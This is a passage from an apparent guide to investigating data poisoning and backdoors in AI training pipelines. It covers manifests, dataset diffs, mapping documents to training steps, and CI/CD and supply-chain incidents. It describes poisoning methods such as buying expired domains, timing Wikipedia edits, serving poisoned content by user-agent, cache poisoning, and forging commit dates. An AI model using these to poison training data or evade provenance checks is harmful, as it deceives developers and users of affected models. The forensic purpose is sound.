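On a full pretraining corpus, then, a sensible investigator starts with text search and computes influence scores, which take far more compute, only for the few thousand documents it finds. The investigator then tests whether the suspect documents can produce the behaviour by training one small model with them and another without them. Small models keep the compute low, and they are a reasonable choice because model size made little difference to the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. If only the first model acquires the backdoor, that is strong evidence that the documents, as a group, caused it. If neither does, the documents may still be responsible, because a small model may be unable to learn a complicated behaviour that a large one picked up.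 The investigator can then look up any implicated documents in the ingestion manifest to see where they came from.

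## Reconstructing a dataset's history from ingestion manifests

Ingestion manifests differ in format from team to team. The table shows an invented row for one web page and what an investigator can conclude from each field.

| Field | Value | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Item ID | web-0093817 | Which entries in later files refer to this page |
| Address requested | A gardening site's page on pruning | Which site to examine, and which other items came from it |
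| Address after redirects | Same | Whether a different site supplied the content |
| Retrieved at | 14 March 2026, 02:17:09 UTC | The page had this content by then, if the clock was right |
| Server response | Success, 48,211 bytes | The crawler received a page and not an error message |
| Raw digest | 9c41…e7 | Whether a surviving copy is the file the crawler received |
| Cleaned-text digest | 5fa0…1b | Which text in the training set came from this page |
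| Parent item | None | Whether the pipeline made this item from another one |
| Job and code version | Job 2217, version 8d3e | What else the same run fetched |

The retrieval time is only the latest possible date for the poisoning, since the attacker may have planted the text a year earlier. Investigators can use the digest to verify what the crawler received, but not to identify who wrote it.

A single manifest row is rarely conclusive, so investigators look for values that the suspect records share. Suppose traceback produced 250 suspect records, and 240 of them came in through job 2217. If that job fetched 96 per cent of the dataset, about 240 of the suspect records would be expected to come from it by chance. If it fetched 2 per cent, only about five would be expected, and investigators need to check everything else the job fetched. They can also use the job number to find the run's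 logs.

Some teams already keep records this detailed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of old Polish texts with a recorded SHA-256 digest for each of 298,102 documents. Every later cleaning step wrote a report with its settings, its inputs, the time and the digest of the script that ran. More often, according to *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026), people check a dataset with one digest of the entire file. If an attacker flips one label among 100,000 rows, that digest changes but doesn't show which row is wrong. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each row, then repeatedly hashing the digests in pairs until one remains at the top. An investigator can compare two such trees from the top down and find one altered row in about 17 steps.

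### Dataset versions and how to compare them

Content-addressed storage systems use a file's digest as its name. When somebody saves an altered file, the new copy gets a new digest and therefore a new name, and the old copy stays until somebody deletes it. A dataset version is then a list of digests, each with its path.

DVC, an open-source tool, keeps such lists in Git, a version-control system, and stores the data itself separately. By default it uses the older hash function MD5. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, so an investigator should recompute SHA-256 digests for any files an attacker might have supplied. lakeFS adds Git-style commits to a whole cloud store, so one commit identifier fixes the state of every object in it. Table formats such as Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake write a new snapshot after each change, listing the data files that make up the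 table at that point.

Datasets on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, are Git repositories, so every change has a commit identifier. A training script that specifies a commit always gets the same files, but one that specifies only the dataset gets the latest version at the time. If the script didn't specify a commit, the investigator should look for it in the training machine's local cache, where Hugging Face's software names folders after the commit it downloaded.

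Old versions are easy to lose because teams expire table snapshots to save space and a repository's owner can squash its history into one commit. A complete history can still contain mistakes. As *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) points out, table formats make each commit all-or-nothing but do not check that the content is what its author intended. A job that silently drops or duplicates rows therefore produces a valid snapshot.

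To compare two versions, the investigator matches their manifests by item ID and then by digest. Items whose IDs appear only in the newer manifest were added, and those whose IDs appear only in the older one were removed. If an ID appears in both with different digests, the item changed. A digest from the older manifest that appears under a new ID usually means a file was renamed. The comparison takes little computing power, since digests for 155 million documents, roughly the size of the largest training set in the study by Souly and colleagues, fill about 5 gigabytes.

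The most useful dataset versions to compare are the last one that produced a clean model and the first one that produced a bad model. If the newer version adds 600,000 documents and alters 1,900, investigators have about 602,000 documents to search instead of perhaps 40 million. The comparison is misleading if the older version already contained the poison and only later training brought the behaviour out, as happened in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

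A change in the cleaning code can also ruin a comparison. If a new release of the filter treats spaces differently, nearly all 40 million cleaned documents get new digests and seem to have changed. The investigator then has to compare the digests of the raw files, or run the old filter on both sets of them.

### From a document to a training step

Suppose the comparison finds one altered page. The page had to pass through several more stages before the model could learn from it, and the link back to the manifest can break at any of them.

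| Stage | What happens to the page | What must survive | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A script strips the markup and decides whether to keep the text | Raw and cleaned digests, settings, code version, list of rejects | The team keeps only the cleaned text |
| Deduplication | The pipeline keeps one of several similar copies | A list of every copy in the group | Only the kept copy's source remains on record |
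| Tokenizing | Software turns the text into a string of numbers | Tokenizer files and an index of where each document starts | The token files contain no item IDs |
| Shuffling | Software rearranges the order | Random seed, shuffling code, order of the input files | The software shuffled in memory and nobody saved the seed |
| Packing | Software joins short texts and cuts long ones to a fixed length | The position of each piece | One document ends up in several places |

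Deduplication can hide how many sites an attacker used. If the attacker posted the same text on 40 sites, the pipeline may keep one copy, and the manifest entry for that copy points to only one site. An investigator with the list of duplicates can find the other 39.

Packing makes it harder to tell when a model trained on a document. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes how the pipeline for the Pythia models joined and split documents to fill sequences of exactly 2,048 tokens. The poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length has an 18 per cent chance of fitting inside one sequence, because it must start in the first 369 positions. Otherwise it is split across two, and if the pipeline shuffles sequences after packing them, the model may train on the two parts weeks apart.

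With good records, the link can survive all of these stages. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) released a set of experimental language models that let anyone work out which documents a model was trained on at each step. The training order is a list of numbered slots, each holding one sequence. Each step uses B = 4,096 sequences, so step t uses slots tB through (t + 1)B − 1. A published seed determines which sequence goes in which slot.

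If a suspect document sits in slot 81,930,123, dividing the slot number by 4,096 and dropping the remainder gives step 20,002. Each step processes about 8.39 million tokens, so the model had trained on about 168 billion by then. The public checkpoints are 40 billion tokens apart, so the investigator can compare the one at 160 billion, from before the model trained on the document, with the one at 200 billion, from after.

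Oba and colleagues also published the mixing proportions, the checksums of the input files and an index of document boundaries. They tested the mapping by retokenizing source documents and comparing the tokens with those the training job had read. Using only public material, they traced 170 sequences from eight points in training to documents that produced exactly the same tokens.

The web portion of their source corpus marks duplicate passages for removal but includes no instructions for applying the marks. They could not fill this gap, so they left the passages in. The marks affect 14.3 per cent of documents but only 1.63 per cent of the text. Another team may have removed those passages, so two models trained on the "same" corpus may have been trained on different text.

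The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that avoids much of the reconstruction by fixing the data order in advance. The method writes all the pretraining data to a fixed file in exact training order and links every stretch of tokens to its source document. If new data arrives during the run, the method preserves the part the model has already read and rewrites only the rest. An investigator would then need both the original and rewritten files, and the step at which the run switched between them.

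Other designs depend more on logging. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a program that streams prepared data from storage in France into an in-memory queue, from which training machines in the United States take batches. Queues like this normally discard a batch once a machine has taken it, so the order of the training data may be lost unless the system logs which file each batch came from.

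In any design, a job that restarts after a machine failure resumes from its last checkpoint. If that checkpoint does not include the data loader's position, the run may repeat or skip data. Oba and colleagues saved the position with every checkpoint. An investigator should check the training log for restarts before trusting a calculated step number.

### Content that changes after listing

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this cheaply by buying expired domains on the list and using them to pair new images with the old captions. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later downloader see different content.

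The $60 estimate for LAION-400M comes from this study. At 2023 prices, that was enough to buy control of about 40,000 images. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. New datasets were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year. An attacker could buy those domains for less than $1,000.

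Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker alters a page just before a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Because Wikipedia publishes full snapshots on a known schedule and copies articles in a fixed order, the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. They estimated that attackers could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles, and between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent in other languages, if nobody limited or banned their accounts. They looked for signs of split-view attacks in two of the image datasets and found none.

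Investigators can borrow the method used to date Wikipedia snapshots. Wikipedia did not publish when it copied each article, but it does publish the time of every edit. The copy must have been made after the last edit it includes and before the first edit it lacks. Because the process reads articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow that window further. The resulting estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average.

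A manifest for a list of addresses needs a digest of each file as the publisher saw it. A manifest for a snapshot also needs the capture time and the article's revision number, so that an investigator can check whether volunteers reverted that revision shortly after the capture.

Publishers have since added SHA-256 digests of the images to six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions (CC3M). Carlini and colleagues gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no digests, and digests protect only people who check them. Two older face datasets had digests, either from the start or added later, and nearly all the third-party download scripts for those datasets ignored them.

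Less has changed for snapshots. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and agencies in four countries, still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times.

### Fetching 1,000 addresses again

Most files whose digests no longer match have changed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 3.3 million CC3M images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. At those rates, a team that tries 1,000 addresses from a five-year-old list will get nothing from about 120, an identical file from 330 and a different file from 550.

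Suppose an investigator has both the publisher's originals and the team's downloads (the numbers from here on are invented). Software that compares images by appearance finds that 500 of the 550 downloads look the same as the originals. Websites often compress or resize images, which changes the digest but not what a person sees. The other 50 look different.

The investigator then checks the domain registration records and finds that twelve of the 550 images are on domains that changed owners after the publisher made the list. Nine of these are among the visibly different images, and eight of those are the same advertisement, which is typical of companies that resell domains. The ninth is an unfamiliar photograph that does not match its caption, so it needs a closer look.

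The other three images on resold domains are the most suspicious because they look almost exactly like the originals. A new owner has little reason to keep hosting a stranger's old photographs with slightly altered pixels, but a clean-label attacker would do that. The investigator should also check the 41 visibly changed images on domains that did not change hands, because someone may have broken into one of those sites.

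When Carlini and colleagues ran a similar check on CC3M, only one domain with more than ten images had both a new owner and visibly changed content, and it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. Comparing exact digests flagged two more domains, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily and their images had been re-encoded. They warn that attackers can craft images to fool software that compares by appearance, so an image that passes this comparison may still be malicious.

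Fetching the addresses again today can help date a change. The investigator compares three digests: the publisher's, the training copy's and today's.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Publisher's and training copy match, today's differs | The change came after the download and did not affect this model |
| Training copy and today's match, publisher's differs | The content changed before the download and stayed changed |
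| Publisher's and today's match, training copy differs | The content changed and then changed back, through a short-lived attack or a temporary fault |
| All three differ | The content changes often, and the investigator needs archived copies |

A copy downloaded today may mislead if the server sends different content to different visitors. By default, img2dataset identifies itself as a specific old version of Firefox, and Carlini and colleagues found that name on 77 per cent of the requests they logged. An attacker could send poisoned images to visitors with that name and clean ones to everyone else. The investigator should therefore fetch each suspect address twice, once with img2dataset's default browser name and once as an ordinary browser.

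### When no manifest exists

Without a manifest, investigators can often still establish where data came from, but they have more trouble establishing what it contained. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the evidence that AI systems leave behind and rates which questions forensic methods can already answer. According to the paper, established techniques are sufficient for finding a dataset's source and how it was obtained. Establishing the state of the data when it was obtained requires adapted techniques, because there is too much data to inspect by hand and automatic anomaly detection is still too unreliable.

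Storage access logs are a good place to start because they can show which account wrote a file and when. Many companies do not have them, because cloud services such as Amazon's S3 do not log access to individual objects unless the customer turns logging on. Without these logs, the storage system's listing still usually gives each file's size and last write time. Command histories and download caches on the engineers' machines may show which dataset someone downloaded and from where.

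If the company bought the data, the invoice and the emails with the seller give a date, a price and often a number of records, which the investigator can use to check other evidence. For example, if the invoice lists 2 million records but the folder holds 2.3 million, the investigator has to account for the other 300,000.

Web archives can narrow down when a page changed. Suppose the Internet Archive captured a page without the poison on 2 March and with it on 30 March, and the storage listing shows that the team's crawler saved its files on 14 March. The archive alone cannot show which version the crawler received. But if the cleaned text survives, the investigator can run the team's filter on both captures and see which result matches the surviving text. Archive indexes also list a digest for every capture, so the investigator can quickly check when a page changed by comparing digests.

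The website's own logs may also help. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and counted the visitors who were downloading a whole dataset. In a typical month, 2,401 IP addresses requested CC3M images from those domains, but only 64 counted as downloaders. To count, an address had to request at least 90 per cent of the CC3M images the researchers controlled, and at least half of its requests had to be for those images. A site owner who kept logs could similarly confirm when a company's crawler visited and which pages it took.

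Staeves and colleagues note that raw data may survive with anyone who took part in acquiring it. But a supplier under suspicion has a reason to hand over a clean copy, so the investigator should ask for evidence from before the incident, such as a backup or an upload receipt with a digest. When entering a reconstructed item in a new manifest, the investigator should give the earliest and latest possible times and the evidence for each, because a single exact time would look as though the crawler had recorded it.

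### Labels and synthetic data

Pipelines often store labels in a separate file, so somebody can change an image's label without changing the image's digest. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes computing one digest over the item's ID, its label and the digests of its files, so that any change to the label changes that digest.

The investigator also needs each label's history, including the old value, the new value, the account that made the change and the time. The investigator can then compare people who labelled the same items. Someone whose errors are nearly all stop signs labelled as speed limit signs stands out from someone who is merely careless, although a misread instruction could produce the same pattern. If the team hired an outside labelling service, that service may hold the only copy of this history.

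The source of synthetic data is the model that generated it, the prompt, and any documents included in the prompt. The manifest should identify all of these, along with the model's exact version and the sampling settings. The team also has to keep the original output, because there is no web address to fetch it from again and rerunning the prompt may produce different text. If many suspect samples share one prompt template, an attacker may have altered the template.

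Even a perfect manifest does not complete the investigation if the model that generated the data has a backdoor. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators need new techniques to examine the AI systems that prepared training data, so an investigation may end at a model that nobody can yet examine reliably.

### Standards and the state of real records

Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, is the main attempt at a common standard for describing datasets. Version 1.1 came out in January 2026, and according to the Open Data Institute, its new adopters include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) lets a publisher record the origin of a whole dataset, one file or a single label, including who supplied that label.

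Digests are optional in Croissant, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for versioned datasets. It advises against them for files that are still changing, because an outdated digest could make the software report an error. This leaves the newest data without a digest. If a file is a list of image addresses, its digest covers only the list, not the images.

*Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) proposes storing each image's history inside the image file so that the two stay together. An investigator should still want a separate copy of the history, since anyone who can edit the image can probably edit its history too.

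The 2025 guidance recommends that publishers hash all raw data and periodically check that it has not changed. Downloaders should discard any file that does not match its hash. Whoever takes in the data should sign it and keep its history in an append-only database, with a new entry for each lasting change, such as cropping an image. These steps would give investigators most of what they need, but if mismatches were as common as in CC3M, discarding them all would remove about 60 per cent of the images still online. The guidance also acknowledges that ordinary web crawls have no original version to hash.

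Their advice not to store suspicious data would harm an investigation, because a rejected file may be the best evidence of what an attacker tried to do. Later guidance from agencies in eight countries, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026), recommends holding outside data on isolated systems while testing it. A team can keep rejected files there to protect itself without destroying evidence. The agencies say methods that track every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

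They ask organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, an inventory of an AI system's components. The existing formats give investigators limited help. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes an alternative, found that SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used software inventory formats, can hold digests but have no systematic way to record how one dataset version led to the next.

Nobody appears to have measured how complete these records are at companies that train large models, but the evidence from public datasets is discouraging. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. Only two of the 13 image datasets that Carlini and colleagues list had digests of their images before publishers began acting on the researchers' advice. Oba and colleagues compared their models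 with five earlier releases of the same type, none of which came with a data order that an outsider could recover.

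## Reconstructing pipeline runs from version-control and CI/CD logs

An ingestion manifest can lead an investigator to the job that brought in the poisoned files, but the investigator also needs to find out who or what wrote the job's settings, approved them and started the run. Suppose a developer adds a website to a dataset's configuration file, and the next model trained on that dataset has a backdoor. The change leaves traces in eight places on its way to the released model.

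The developer saves the change as a commit, which is a recorded version of all the files in a Git repository, and pushes it to a hosting server such as GitHub. A colleague reviews it in a pull request, a page for discussing a proposed change before merging it. The merge starts a workflow run, in which the CI/CD service runs scripted steps on a build machine. That machine packs the code and its supporting software into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on different computers. A scheduler such as Kubernetes or Slurm runs the image as a job on the training cluster. When training ends, the job uploads the weights to a model registry, and a release step puts one version into service.

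| Step | Who writes the record | What it identifies | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Git on the developer's computer | Commit ID, parent's ID, names, two dates | As long as a branch or tag leads to it |
| Push and review | Hosting server | Account, time, commits before and after, reviewers | Pull requests stay with the repository; GitHub's audit log lasts 180 days, but its Git events only seven |
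| Workflow run | CI/CD service | Run number, commit, trigger, account, result | 90 days on GitHub |
| Build machine | The program that runs the job | Commands, software versions, errors | 90 days for the log; GitHub deletes its own machines after each job |
| Container image | Image registry | Image digest, tags, upload time | Until a person or a clean-up rule deletes it |
| Cluster job | Scheduler | Job number, account, image, start and end | One hour for Kubernetes events; Slurm's accounting records stay until an administrator purges them |
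| Model registry | Registry server | Model version, source run, account | Until somebody deletes it |
| Release | Cloud provider | Account, action, time, network address | 90 days in Amazon's event history; 400 days in Google Cloud's administrator log |

### How long the records last

Poisoned data can go unnoticed for months, so a 90-day lifetime is short. Until 1 October 2026, GitHub kept the record of a run for more than 400 days, even after its detailed log had expired (GitHub, *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses*, 2026). Investigators could still see that a job had run on a particular commit and whether it succeeded. The record and the log now expire together, so an investigator who starts work in December 2026 on a repository with default settings will find no runs from August or earlier.

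Owners of private GitHub repositories can extend the retention period to 400 days, but public repositories are limited to 90. According to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*, a new setting applies only to new records. Raising the limit at the start of an investigation therefore does not preserve existing records, so the investigator has to export old runs before they expire.

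The audit log is a separate record of what members of an organisation did. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* lists its fields, which include the account, action, repository, time, country and, if the organisation has turned this on, network address. Entries for Git operations last only a week. Exports of those entries also leave out pushes that result from merging a pull request in a web browser, which is how many teams merge everything, so an investigator who finds no push in an export cannot conclude that the code was unchanged. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers keep audit logs indefinitely by default, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*.

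### Forged commit dates

Every Git commit has an author date for the original change and a committer date for this version of the commit. Both come from the developer's computer, and the developer can set either to any value with a single command. The author's name and email address are equally easy to fake. The server's record of the push is much harder to forge, because the server supplies the time and ties the push to a logged-in account. On GitHub, each entry in this record holds the commit before the push, the commit after it, the branch, the time, the type of activity and the account, according to Docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0*, a copy of GitHub's own interface description.

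In a hypothetical case, commit c41f adds a poisoned source to a dataset. The commit carries the name of an engineer who left the company on 10 February.

| Evidence | Time (UTC) | Who supplied the time |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer dates of c41f | 3 February, 10:12 | Whoever made the commit |
| Parent commit 8b20, a merge that GitHub created and signed | 6 March, 15:40 | GitHub |
| Push that moved the main branch from 8b20 to c41f | 11 March, 02:14 | GitHub |
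| First workflow run on c41f | 11 March, 02:15 | CI/CD service |

The late push proves little, because developers often commit a change and push it weeks later. The parent commit, 8b20, is better evidence. A commit's ID is a digest of its contents, dates and parent's ID, so nobody could have made c41f before 8b20 existed. Somebody therefore made c41f between 6 and 11 March, after the engineer had left, and gave it false dates. If 8b20 had been an ordinary commit from a developer's laptop, its date could also have been false, and the investigator would have needed other proof that 8b20 did not exist in February.

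An old author date on a Git commit is usually harmless, because Git keeps the original author date and sets a new committer date when developers move a commit onto a newer version of the code. A committer date earlier than the parent commit's is more suspicious, although a wrong clock or a Git option that copies the author date into the committer date can also cause it.

GitHub's activity view shows a repository's pushes to anyone with read access (GitHub, *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*). These include force pushes, which replace a branch's history and can hide a commit. Before GitHub introduced the view in May 2023, users had to contact support to see a repository's pushes (GitHub, 2023).

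### Signed build records

An attestation is a signed statement that a named system produced a given output from given inputs. Two open standards cover most of its format. The in-toto standard defines the outer statement, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the fields that describe a build. The table shows example values for these fields from an invented training run.

| Field | Contents | Example |
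|---|---|---|
| subject | Name and digest of each output | Weights file, digest 7be2…40 |
| predicateType | The kind of statement | SLSA build provenance, version 1 |
| buildType | How to interpret the parameters | Training workflow |
| externalParameters | Settings that the person or program requesting the run could choose | Repository, workflow file, configuration name |
| internalParameters | Settings that the platform chose | Machine type |
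| resolvedDependencies | Materials the run used, ideally with digests | Code commit, container image, dataset manifest |
| builder | The platform that ran the job | The company's training service |
| metadata | Run number, start and finish | Run 5512, 12 to 19 March |

The signature covers the whole statement, so changing any field invalidates the signature. Signing services often also record these statements in public logs, which makes later removal easier to detect.

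To trace a misbehaving model to its training data, an investigator hashes the deployed weights, finds the SLSA provenance statement with that digest under "subject", and reads the digest of the dataset manifest from it. Searching all the company's statements for the same manifest digest then finds other models trained on that data. The search may miss some, because SLSA requires only a best effort in listing dependencies. For example, a file that the training script downloads halfway through the run may not be listed.

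Model signing lets someone who downloads a model confirm that its files are the ones the publisher signed. In the format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of digests. The signature doesn't record how the publisher trained the model, so a backdoored model that its publisher signed in good faith passes the check.

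AI bills of materials can also link a model to its data. The current versions of SPDX and CycloneDX both have fields for models and datasets, and SPDX can record that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset. These inventories help investigators find affected models quickly, especially if software generated them during the run. An inventory written by hand from the project plan may omit last-minute changes.

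### Why a valid attestation can accompany poisoned data

An attestation, like a digest, cannot reveal poison that was already in the data when the pipeline hashed it. The training service still signs an accurate statement with the correct digests of the manifest and the weights, because the statement covers how the service produced the model, not whether the data was fit to train on.

The same thing happened with ordinary software in May 2026, in an attack that began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). All of them had valid attestations. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including the Python library for using models from Mistral, a French AI company.

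According to SLSA (2026), the attackers opened a pull request from their own copy of the repository, and a badly configured workflow ran the pull request's code with the project's privileges. That code put poisoned files in a cache of downloaded components that different workflows shared. When the real release workflow later loaded the cache, it ran the attackers' code, which took a temporary login token from the machine's memory and published the packages. The attestations correctly identified the build service, the repository and the workflow, so a check that the package came from the expected builder would have passed.

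SLSA grades build systems by how well they resist this. At Build Level 2, which npm's built-in attestations reach, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache and that code inside a build cannot access the signing credentials. A system that met those requirements would have stopped the cache poisoning, but not a poisoned dataset, which enters the run openly as an input.

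The ordinary run log contained a better clue than the attestation. Both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure" because a test step caught a problem after publication. Standard tools for checking SLSA records ignore that status. In a training pipeline, an investigator can likewise look for a model in the registry whose source run failed or stopped early.

SLSA also recommends signed source records and independent rebuilds. The records, part of its Source Track, give details of the commit, such as which accounts were involved and whether the required review took place. They would help show how a change to a dataset's configuration was accepted. An independent party can also rebuild the software on separate machines and compare the results. This is practical for a small package but rarely for a large model, because training takes a lot of computing and two runs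 seldom produce identical weights.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

In December 2024, attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to four versions of a popular Python library for computer vision published by Ultralytics. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users noticed when their processors ran at full load and the published package did not match the code on GitHub.

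The package index's upload times bound the period of exposure. Version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Its replacement, 8.3.42, was also malicious and stayed up for an hour. Two more malicious versions appeared on 7 December.

Attestations helped trace the attack, though they did not prevent it. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), published by PyPI, the Python package index, explains that the first two versions had attestations from the project's usual workflow. This meant the attackers could not have uploaded them directly with a stolen password, so the malicious code had to come from the repository or the build. It had come from the build cache. The later two versions had no attestation and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a direct upload.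 The attackers had used an old access token that nobody had revoked.

A team can apply the same test to its models. If every legitimate model comes with an attestation, a model without one probably reached the registry by another route.

### tj-actions, March 2025

More than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable workflow component that lists which files a commit changed. On 14 March 2025, an attacker altered it to print passwords and access tokens from the build machine's memory into the workflow log. The earliest known target was agentkit, an open-source toolkit for AI agents from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

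Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the stolen credentials back through three other projects. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, gave the time of the last step down to the second. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published the period when a component from one of those projects, reviewdog, was dangerous.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence or source |
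|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024, 02:39 | A pull request steals a token from a maintainer of SpotBugs, a code-checking tool | The pull request, which the maintainer confirmed |
| 11 March 2025, 10:50:16 | Somebody uses the token to give a throwaway account access to SpotBugs | Gil and colleagues' internal tools, and the maintainer |
| 11 March, 10:52:22 | The account adds a branch that steals a reviewdog maintainer's token, and deletes it one second later | Activity view |
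| 11 March, 18:42 to 20:31 | reviewdog's component runs malicious code | CISA |
| 14 March, 15:10 | The attacker gets a token that can change agentkit | Gil and colleagues, who also found the malicious commit in agentkit's workflow log |
| 14 March, 16:57:45 | All 361 version tags of tj-actions point to one malicious commit | Esler |

The activity view preserved a branch that had existed for a second, but other records were missing. The attacker moved the version tag of reviewdog's component to a commit in a separate copy of the repository, without making a visible commit to the component itself. GitHub's audit log does not record tag pushes for organisations on the free plan. The accounts involved were also no longer public. Gil and colleagues still recovered the commits, because GitHub stores commits from all copies of a repository in a shared network, where anyone with the right ID can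 open them.

In the SpotBugs theft, the malicious pull request of 6 December started a workflow. Public repositories can keep workflow logs for at most 90 days, so that log would have expired by 6 March, five days before the attacker used the stolen token. The researchers could still identify the method because the pull request remained. Under the current rules, GitHub would have deleted the record of the run along with the log.

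Because the malware wrote the stolen secrets to the workflow logs, investigators could see which projects had leaked them. The number fell from a feared 23,000 repositories to 218, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*. CISA told organisations to check all use of the component from the start of 12 March to noon on 15 March. That period starts almost three days before the time Esler gives, which is sensible because checking a few extra days does far less harm than missing an exposed machine.

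### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Attackers compromised it through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its pipeline. On 19 March 2026, they used Trivy's service account, aqua-bot, to publish a malicious Trivy release and move 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's workflow component, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. This gave them LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and on 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the package index.

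LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concluded that the attackers had bypassed the official CI/CD workflow. To check whether they had tampered with earlier releases, the team downloaded each one since version 1.78.0, computed its SHA-256 digest and compared its contents with the corresponding Git commit. All the releases matched. This method needs no workflow logs, so it still works after they have expired.

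Published accounts disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI is the better source for the upload and quarantine times because its report draws on the index's own records. Counting from 10:39, its figure puts the quarantine at 13:11 UTC.

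The difference affects anyone trying to find out which of their machines installed the malware. LiteLLM's notice includes scripts, contributed by a user, that search a company's CI/CD logs for the two versions. By default they cover jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so they would miss the last 27 minutes. They also treat a log they cannot retrieve as having no match. The GitHub script would report "No matches found" if run today on a repository with default settings, because the logs from March have expired. An investigator should change the script to report the number of logs it could not read alongside the matches.

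Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reported any tampering with training data. But the malware collected cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens, which an attacker could use to write to a dataset store or start a training job. If an unexplained change to a dataset came from a legitimate account, investigators should check whether any machine holding that account's credentials had installed a compromised package in the weeks before the change.

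### Runs and changes that the pipeline does not log

Researchers often start training by hand, from a terminal or a notebook (a document that combines code with its results). Such a run has no workflow record and often no commit. The notebook may also be misleading, because its author can run the cells in any order, edit them afterwards and delete some before saving. Staeves and colleagues list other traces, such as transfers between machines and, for rented hardware, usage logs and payments. An investigator can also compare the cluster's job records with the list of workflow runs. If a job used many processors for several days and has no matching run, the owner of the account that started it needs to explain it.

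A record that a job used the tag "v2" doesn't establish which code ran, because a tag is a readable label for a commit and its owner can move it to another commit. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* points out that the release page, the tag's name and the published date all stay the same after such a move. Container image tags can be moved in the same way, as can the labels in many model registries, such as "production". GitHub's job logs do show the commit that each component's tag pointed to when the job started, so Gil and colleagues could search agentkit's logs for a malicious commit. For images and models, the team has to record the digest when the job runs.

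Service accounts, which belong to automated systems, make it hard to tell an attacker's actions from routine work. Grafana Labs, a software company, lost credentials in the TanStack attack and replaced all but one, which it missed. Three days later the attacker was making commits as the company's delivery bot, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company identified and reverted every change by the affected accounts, and reviewed 2,300 pull requests in one critical repository. It also checked logs from its login system, cloud providers and clusters. Investigators can narrow such a search if each system has its own access token, because GitHub lets administrators list the events associated with one token.

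Coding agents make attribution harder still. GitHub's audit log lists events by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, under its own name, so an administrator can filter for them. But an agent running on a developer's laptop usually uses the developer's Git settings and saved login, so the commit, the push and the audit entry all show the developer's name. Some agents add a co-author line to the commit message, but anyone can delete that line or write a false one. The agent's session history, if it is still on the laptop, may be the only record of whether the developer asked for the change.

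## Reconstructing how the model changed from its checkpoints

Pipeline logs can show which job trained a model and on what data. To find out when the model began to misbehave, an investigator has to test the checkpoints that the job saved during training.

### What a checkpoint holds

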